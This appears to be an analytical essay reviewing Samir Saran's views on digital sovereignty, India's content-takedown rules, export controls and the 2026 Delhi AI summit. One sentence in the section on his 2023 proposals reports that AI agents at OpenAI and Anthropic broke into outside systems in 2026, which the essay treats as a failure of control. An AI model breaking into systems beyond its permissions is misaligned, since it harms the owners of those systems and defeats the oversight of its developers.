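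Reviewers mostly liked the book. Datta (2025), in *Cold comfort in the rise of digital technology*, called it sweeping and said its history is mainly European, from Magna Carta to the Peace of Westphalia, which is odd for a book that objects to imported norms. Doszpodné Polgár recommended it but wanted more examples of what has worked. Qadri objected to its use of Samuel Huntington, the American theorist of a "clash of civilisations", and warned that thinking of people as transnational tribes could encourage ethnic conflict. The review site Brhat read the book as a call for technology policy based on Indian ideas such as dharma, or duty, though much of that philosophy seems to be the reviewer's own.

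Jaya Bhattacharji Rose's blog post *GeoTechnography* quotes several endorsements, including one from Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, which is ORF's largest Indian donor. Reliance sold stakes in its digital business, Jio Platforms, to Facebook and Google in 2020. In the excerpt, Saran and Sarma accuse only American companies of defying governments, but their point about private control of public infrastructure would apply just as well to Reliance, an Indian conglomerate with hundreds of millions of mobile subscribers.

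### Who gains power over speech

Saran and Mattoo mention India's 2021 social media rules with approval, as an attempt to make big tech follow national regulations and directives on content. The obvious worry is that such rules transfer power over speech from companies to a ministry without giving citizens any more of it.

The government issued the rules on 25 February 2021. Nachiappan and Rajeev (2021) write in *Big Tech confronts India's Internet Governance Framework* that the government said it needed the rules for national security and public order, while the companies said the rules could erode fundamental rights. As the deadline for compliance approached, the authorities raided Twitter's Delhi office, which Access Now (2021), a digital rights group, called intimidation. In June, three UN special rapporteurs wrote that the rules did not appear to meet international standards on privacy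 and free expression, according to The Markup.

Indian officials can get a post removed in two ways, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows blocking orders on specified grounds. Section 79 protects a platform from liability for what its users post, but the platform can lose that protection if it leaves up material the government has told it is unlawful. The 2021 rules build on Section 79. A platform will usually delete a post if keeping it risks a lawsuit and deleting it carries little risk.

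The government has since extended its reach. It tried to set up its own fact-checking unit, but the Supreme Court put the unit on hold in March 2024. In October 2025 it amended the rules to formalise Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) argues that this process has few safeguards. X, formerly Twitter, told a court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025, according to Gupta's *X Corp vs Sahyog Portal*. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier, according to Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*. Those totals don't show how many removals were justified, and automated blocking may explain part of the increase. But Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (2026) found that journalists,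 activists and political parties were among those affected. LiveLaw, a legal news service, went to court in November to restore two Instagram videos that reported on Supreme Court proceedings (LiveLaw 2026).

The courts have ruled partly for each side. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge. It held that Sahyog merely facilitates notices and is not an instrument of censorship, and that the constitution permits reasonable regulation, as SCC Online reports. X has appealed. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court ruled that natural justice requires telling users about an order against them, though the rules do not, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). In December the government asked platforms to share takedown notices with the users concerned, but according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), the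 advice does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A.

Saran partly answers this objection. He and Mattoo complain that "governing elites", as well as companies, have kept citizens out of these decisions, and he and Sarma reject big government outright. He could also fairly reply that executives in California already decide what Indians may post, and that Indians cannot vote them out as they can a minister in Delhi. But in the speech and essays he proposes no independent regulator, no court order before a removal and no right for users to see the removal order, all of which would help keep a ministry from abusing the power.

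Some of his examples also count against his argument. Saran and Sarma present Nigeria's ban as the dilemma of a state with little technical capacity, although the government acted after Twitter had deleted a tweet by the president. They cite WhatsApp's refusal to break encryption as a case of companies undermining "governments and citizens", but encryption protects citizens, including from their own government. Saran himself had warned in 2021 that intrusive technology would take away what democracies had gained.

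### How alike the two threats are

One could object to pairing big tech with red tech because an advertising company and a one-party state are different kinds of thing. Users can leave Facebook and governments can fine or sue it, but nobody outside the party has much power over the Chinese leadership.

Saran's argument treats American platforms and Chinese technology less evenly than the slogan suggests. In their 2022 essay, he and Mattoo note that outsiders can lobby for change in Washington and Brussels but have no equivalent opening in China. At Black Hat he called the Chinese model more dangerous and described American companies as the best hope for new ground rules. *Technology, Order and Disorder*, the Lowy Institute's summary of an interview with him, similarly distinguishes lightly regulated American companies from Chinese ones that serve their state. He wants to make American boardrooms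 accountable and shut out Chinese state accounts.

Events since 2022 have made the American half of the comparison look more political. Tech Policy Press' *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty* describes an increasingly blurred line between the interests of American technology companies and those of the Trump administration. Kratsios promoted American AI at the Delhi summit as a means to "strategic autonomy", according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and cloud services to Nayara Energy, India's second-largest private refinery. The EU had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is partly Russian-owned, so an American company was enforcing a European decision inside India with no Indian authority involved.

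That supports Saran's concern about dependence better than most of his own examples do. Still, Nayara could take Microsoft to court in Delhi, and service resumed within days. X and WhatsApp have also fought the Indian government before Indian judges, which is hard to reconcile with Saran and Sarma's charge that such companies act with impunity.

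## 2023 to 2026: AI governance and the Global South

In May 2023 Saran wrote *AI, democracy and the global order* with Manuel Muñiz, the provost of IE University in Spain (Muñiz and Saran, 2023). GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard had all come out within a fortnight that March, and the G7's leaders had just discussed AI at their summit in Hiroshima. Muñiz and Saran argue that diplomats have wrongly treated technology as a matter for energy, finance or defence ministries. Climate policy was once left to scientists and technical experts in much the same way but now also involves foreign policy, and they want the same to happen with AI.

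They argue that AI will change which states hold power and how they use it, partly by creating new kinds of conflict in cyberspace and outer space. They also expect AI to concentrate the returns from growth in some regions and firms and deprive others, and models that learn from people's data to worsen existing biases in countries where the social contract is already weak. No single ministry deals with all of these problems.

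The comparison with climate is good but less encouraging than they suggest. Heads of government have negotiated over climate for three decades, yet Saran himself complained in December 2025 that "Governments have signed the Paris Agreement, but banks have not." AI companies could be as hard to bind to an agreement as the banks.

### Existential risk

Early on, Muñiz and Saran briefly warn that AI can create disruptive tools that are "potentially inimical to our very existence". They then turn to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI that can teach itself any cognitive task a human can do. They report that "many believe" AGI will pose an existential threat, without adopting that view. Their own, vaguer claim is that an AGI that is carelessly designed, or whose workings nobody can inspect, could compromise "fundamental elements of our humanity", and that AGI could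 then come to mediate what being human means.

They don't estimate how likely this is or explain how it would happen, and none of the agreements they propose is aimed at it. They don't ask for tests before a model's release, licences or a limit on how capable a system may become. The essay shows that Saran took the worry seriously enough to mention it in 2023, but it doesn't support a stronger claim about his views on extinction.

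### What became of the proposals

Muñiz and Saran call a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, "a good start". No such ban is in force, and India is one of the obstacles. In December 2023, seven months after the essay, India was one of only four countries to vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons. It prefers to discuss them under an older treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus.

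They also wanted rules for cyberspace, especially on "offensive actions conducted by autonomous bots". The UN adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it deals with criminal offences and the sharing of evidence, and the UN's norms for how states behave online are still voluntary. The concern about bots looks farsighted now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. A treaty on how states attack one another would not have covered those incidents, though, because they were failures of control at private companies. Saran does not appear to have commented on them.

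The main international plan for taxing the largest digital companies where their users live stalled after the US government rejected it in January 2025. India dropped its own levy on online advertising that April. The nearest thing to the charter of digital rights is the UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which is not binding. Muñiz and Saran wanted governments to support UNESCO's framework for AI ethics, which UNESCO's members had already adopted in 2021.

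Democracies have made little more progress toward a common approach. The EU has a binding AI Act, but the United States has no federal equivalent. A Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, comes closest to a shared text, but it lets each signatory decide how far to apply it to private companies.

### From wanting export limits to attacking them

Governments have acted most on exports. Muñiz and Saran had warned that "unfettered exports" of some technologies could help governments suppress dissent and build up their armed forces. In April 2026, a US House committee advanced a range of export-control bills, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Another bill then before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

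On 12 June 2026 Washington went further and put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* describes this as the first time such controls applied to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, rather than to the chips it runs on. Washington later removed the controls.

Twelve days after they began, Saran spoke at the Primakov Readings, a foreign policy forum in Moscow. He attacked the "new export control ethic emerging around AI", said it would create divides like never before, and warned that "Technology is going to create an underclass." The quotations come from a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, carried by Russia Herald as *Unipolar world is dead*. RT had its own reasons to feature an Indian guest criticising American policy, and the report quotes him only in fragments.

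His two positions are compatible if the limits he wanted in 2023 were meant for surveillance tools and weapons, and the limits he attacked in 2026 kept general-purpose models from poor countries. In practice the two kinds of technology are hard to separate, because a model that helps a clinic with its records may also help an army find flaws in an enemy's software. Muñiz and Saran didn't say who should decide which technologies to limit. The state that owns the technology usually decides, and India mostly buys its technology from other countries.

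Export controls may also matter less than Saran fears. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, poorer countries would get comparable models after a delay, and their disadvantage would come more from the cost of running those models. Saran also told the Moscow forum that there would be "no real superpower in the next 25-30 years". That is hard to reconcile with his complaint, since a government that can withhold the best models from everyone else has a good deal of power.

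### India as a "development superpower"

Saran proposes the "development superpower", a phrase he and Tharoor had used in 2020, as an alternative to the American and Chinese kinds of power. He explained the idea more fully in an interview for Asia Media Centre's *Dr Samir Saran* (2025), while visiting New Zealand as a Prime Minister's Fellow. A development superpower has influence because it solves everyday problems that billions of people share, such as hunger, illiteracy, poor health care and patchy connectivity. It doesn't need to lead in military strength, patents or science.

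Saran describes a division of labour in which the state builds physical and digital infrastructure, sets rules and pays targeted subsidies, and private firms and social entrepreneurs then work out how to serve poor customers without losing money. His examples include bank accounts linked to a digital identity, micro-insurance, low-cost solar power and cheap mobile data. (Mobile data is cheap in large part because of the price war that Reliance, an ORF donor, started in 2016 with its Jio network.) He calls this model "India's most important export" and says other developing countries increasingly want the practical knowledge behind it.

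The digital part has two layers. The lower one is India Stack, a publicly owned set of systems for identity, payments and records, with open interfaces that any firm's software can connect to. Private companies compete in the upper one, which Saran calls a "lifestyle" layer. For example, a street vendor can use the public systems to open an account with her digital identity and take payments by phone, and a private lender can then design a small loan for her. Saran thinks democracy drove the development of this system, because Indian politicians lose elections unless they improve people's lives within a few years, and digital tools let them do it on a large scale. That may explain why Indian governments kept investing in the system, but not why so many other poor democracies built nothing like it.

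Saran was talking about welfare and payments in the interview, and he mentioned AI only as a heavy user of energy. But his argument also applies to AI. If India advanced by spreading known technology rather than inventing it, it might do the same with AI. On 24 December 2025 ORF published his commentary *Beyond Chips, Data Centres Lies India's AI Opportunity*, whose title places the opportunity outside hardware.

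Eight days earlier he had spoken at a closed meeting in Menlo Park, California, which Carnegie India, ORF and ORF America held to prepare for the coming AI summit. According to ORF America's summary, *The Need for New Deals*, the participants wanted India to extend its digital public infrastructure to AI agents and concentrate on fields such as health care and education. They preferred edge AI, which runs on phones and other local devices, to direct competition on frontier models. They also wanted data centres before chip factories, and warned against "premature regulation". The summary doesn't show which of these views Saran shared, and the warning about regulation is in some tension with his own call in 2022 for "political regulation".

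### The Delhi summit

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. ORF held 22 events in the six months before it. Siddharth Yadav, Elizabeth Heyes and Anirban Sarma wrote the ORF Middle East report on those events, so its findings are theirs, not Saran's.

Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces the shift in these summits' focus from existential risk in 2023 to development and the spread of AI in Delhi in 2026. The companies present endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which call for more openness about how people use AI and for AI systems that include neglected languages and cultures of the Global South. Critics thought the commitments weak on child safety and national security, according to 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*. The summit produced no treaty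 of the kind Muñiz and Saran had asked for, and the American delegation rejected global governance. Switzerland will host the next summit.

The summit achieved more on investment. ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that Reliance said it was ready to invest $110 billion over seven years in what it calls sovereign AI infrastructure, including data centres. Earlier that month, the Indian budget had offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres. A country that gives up two decades of tax to attract suppliers is not in a strong position to dictate terms to them. That weakens Muñiz and Saran's prediction that India's choices about AI "will determine how billions of people use it".

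Saran's own verdict on the summit is hard to find, and his sharpest reported words on AI in 2026 are the ones from Moscow.

### Using AI or building it

The Indian government has largely chosen to focus on using AI. In February 2026 its press office, PIB, described an "AI diffusion" strategy to get AI into farming, medicine and public services across the whole population. The main argument for this is cost. In *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, points to the huge resources that large models need and doubts that India can build every part of AI for itself. It defines sovereignty more modestly, as the ability to choose technology according to the national interest, and recommends open-source models and practical uses. Brookings reports that many panellists at the summit made similar arguments and often mentioned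 Indian languages as the place to start.

A good AI model doesn't guarantee wide use. In a conversation at the summit, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI's abilities were growing faster than companies and developing economies were adopting it. Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, drew on India's experience in his reply. According to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, he called diffusion "an art and a science" that takes institutions, policy and trust. India has more practice at diffusion than almost any other country, which is the best reason to think it could gain more from AI than its research spending would suggest.

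But India Stack is an imperfect precedent because its lower layer is public and Indian. Most UPI payments pass through two American-backed apps, Google Pay and PhonePe, but this does limited harm because Indian institutions own the underlying system and set its rules. An Indian health service built on an American frontier model would instead have local firms on top and a foreign company at the base. Saran and Sarma object to this arrangement in *GeoTechnoGraphy*.

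Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, also made the objection. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) reports that he gave the warning in October 2026, and he repeated it at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November. He said India now exports data and imports intelligence, much as it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth under British rule. The large number of Indians using ChatGPT is therefore no measure of success, he argued, according to Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026). Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that he wants Indian models that work in Indian languages and by voice. Sarvam sells such models, so he would gain if the government agreed.

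Others without a company to promote have made similar arguments. Amitabh Kant, a former head of NITI Aayog, told the summit that India supplies nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine their language models. In Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models*, he warns that those companies could sell the improved models back at high prices. The percentage is hard to check because the companies don't publish such figures.

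The cotton comparison is wrong in one respect. India no longer has a bale of cotton once it has sold it, but Indian firms can still train on data that an American company has already used, if they can obtain it and afford the computing power. Saran unexpectedly supports Raghavan on the more important point. In the November 2026 interview that Webindia123 carried, he said that China's strength in rare earths comes from refining them, since the ore "comes from everywhere". He wanted India to build similar strength in electronics and semiconductors. If power belongs to whoever processes the raw material, then in AI it belongs to whoever trains the models, and a country that only supplies data and customers has little power.

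A third course is to make something that the AI industry can't easily do without. Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarises an essay that rejects a "sovereignty moonshot" and advises India to seek bargaining power at bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors. Bhandari (2026), also writing for Carnegie, argues that India's semiconductor mission has quietly outperformed its AI mission. He thinks India should ask what the world needs, instead of what it can build on other people's infrastructure. This approach is close to Saran's refining argument. It seems to me a better guide for India than the idea of a development superpower, because any gratitude from countries that have learned from India's payment system won't stop a foreign supplier from cutting India off.

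### If access ends

The June export controls made that danger real. Participants at Menlo Park had discussed it six months earlier under the name "model assurance", meaning guarantees that countries can keep using foreign models regardless of geopolitics. Such guarantees would be hard to rely on, because Washington imposed the controls after pledging with India in February to put growth ahead of restriction.

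The Menlo Park group also suggested a safer method, which is to keep a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, inside the country. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer. This works only for models whose developers release the weights, and the participants worried that such models were falling further behind closed ones.

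The strongest open models are Chinese. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes that the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable ones at almost the same time as the American controls. The choice is awkward for a critic of "red tech" like Saran, because a downloaded Chinese model could protect India from an American cut-off. Beijing can't switch off a copy running in Mumbai or read what its users type, which removes two common fears about Chinese equipment. But it could still have shaped what the model says about Taiwan or the Indian border, and an Indian buyer would have to test for that.

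India would also need to test American models before using them in hospitals or welfare offices, which is the practical case for an Indian AI safety institute. The government announced one in January 2025, as a network of universities and research bodies, but it needs staff, computing power and early access to models before it can find many flaws. Some in Delhi's foreign policy circles see a wider purpose. In the foreword to *India's AI Gambit*, a January 2026 NatStrat paper, the former ambassador Pankaj Saran cites a petition with more than 120,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He argues that India can demand responsible behaviour from the leading developers because it gives them customers, talent and data.

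A well-equipped institute would also give India some of the say over algorithms that Samir Saran has wanted since 2022. India wouldn't need its own frontier model for this, because developers who wanted government contracts would have to respond to the institute's findings.
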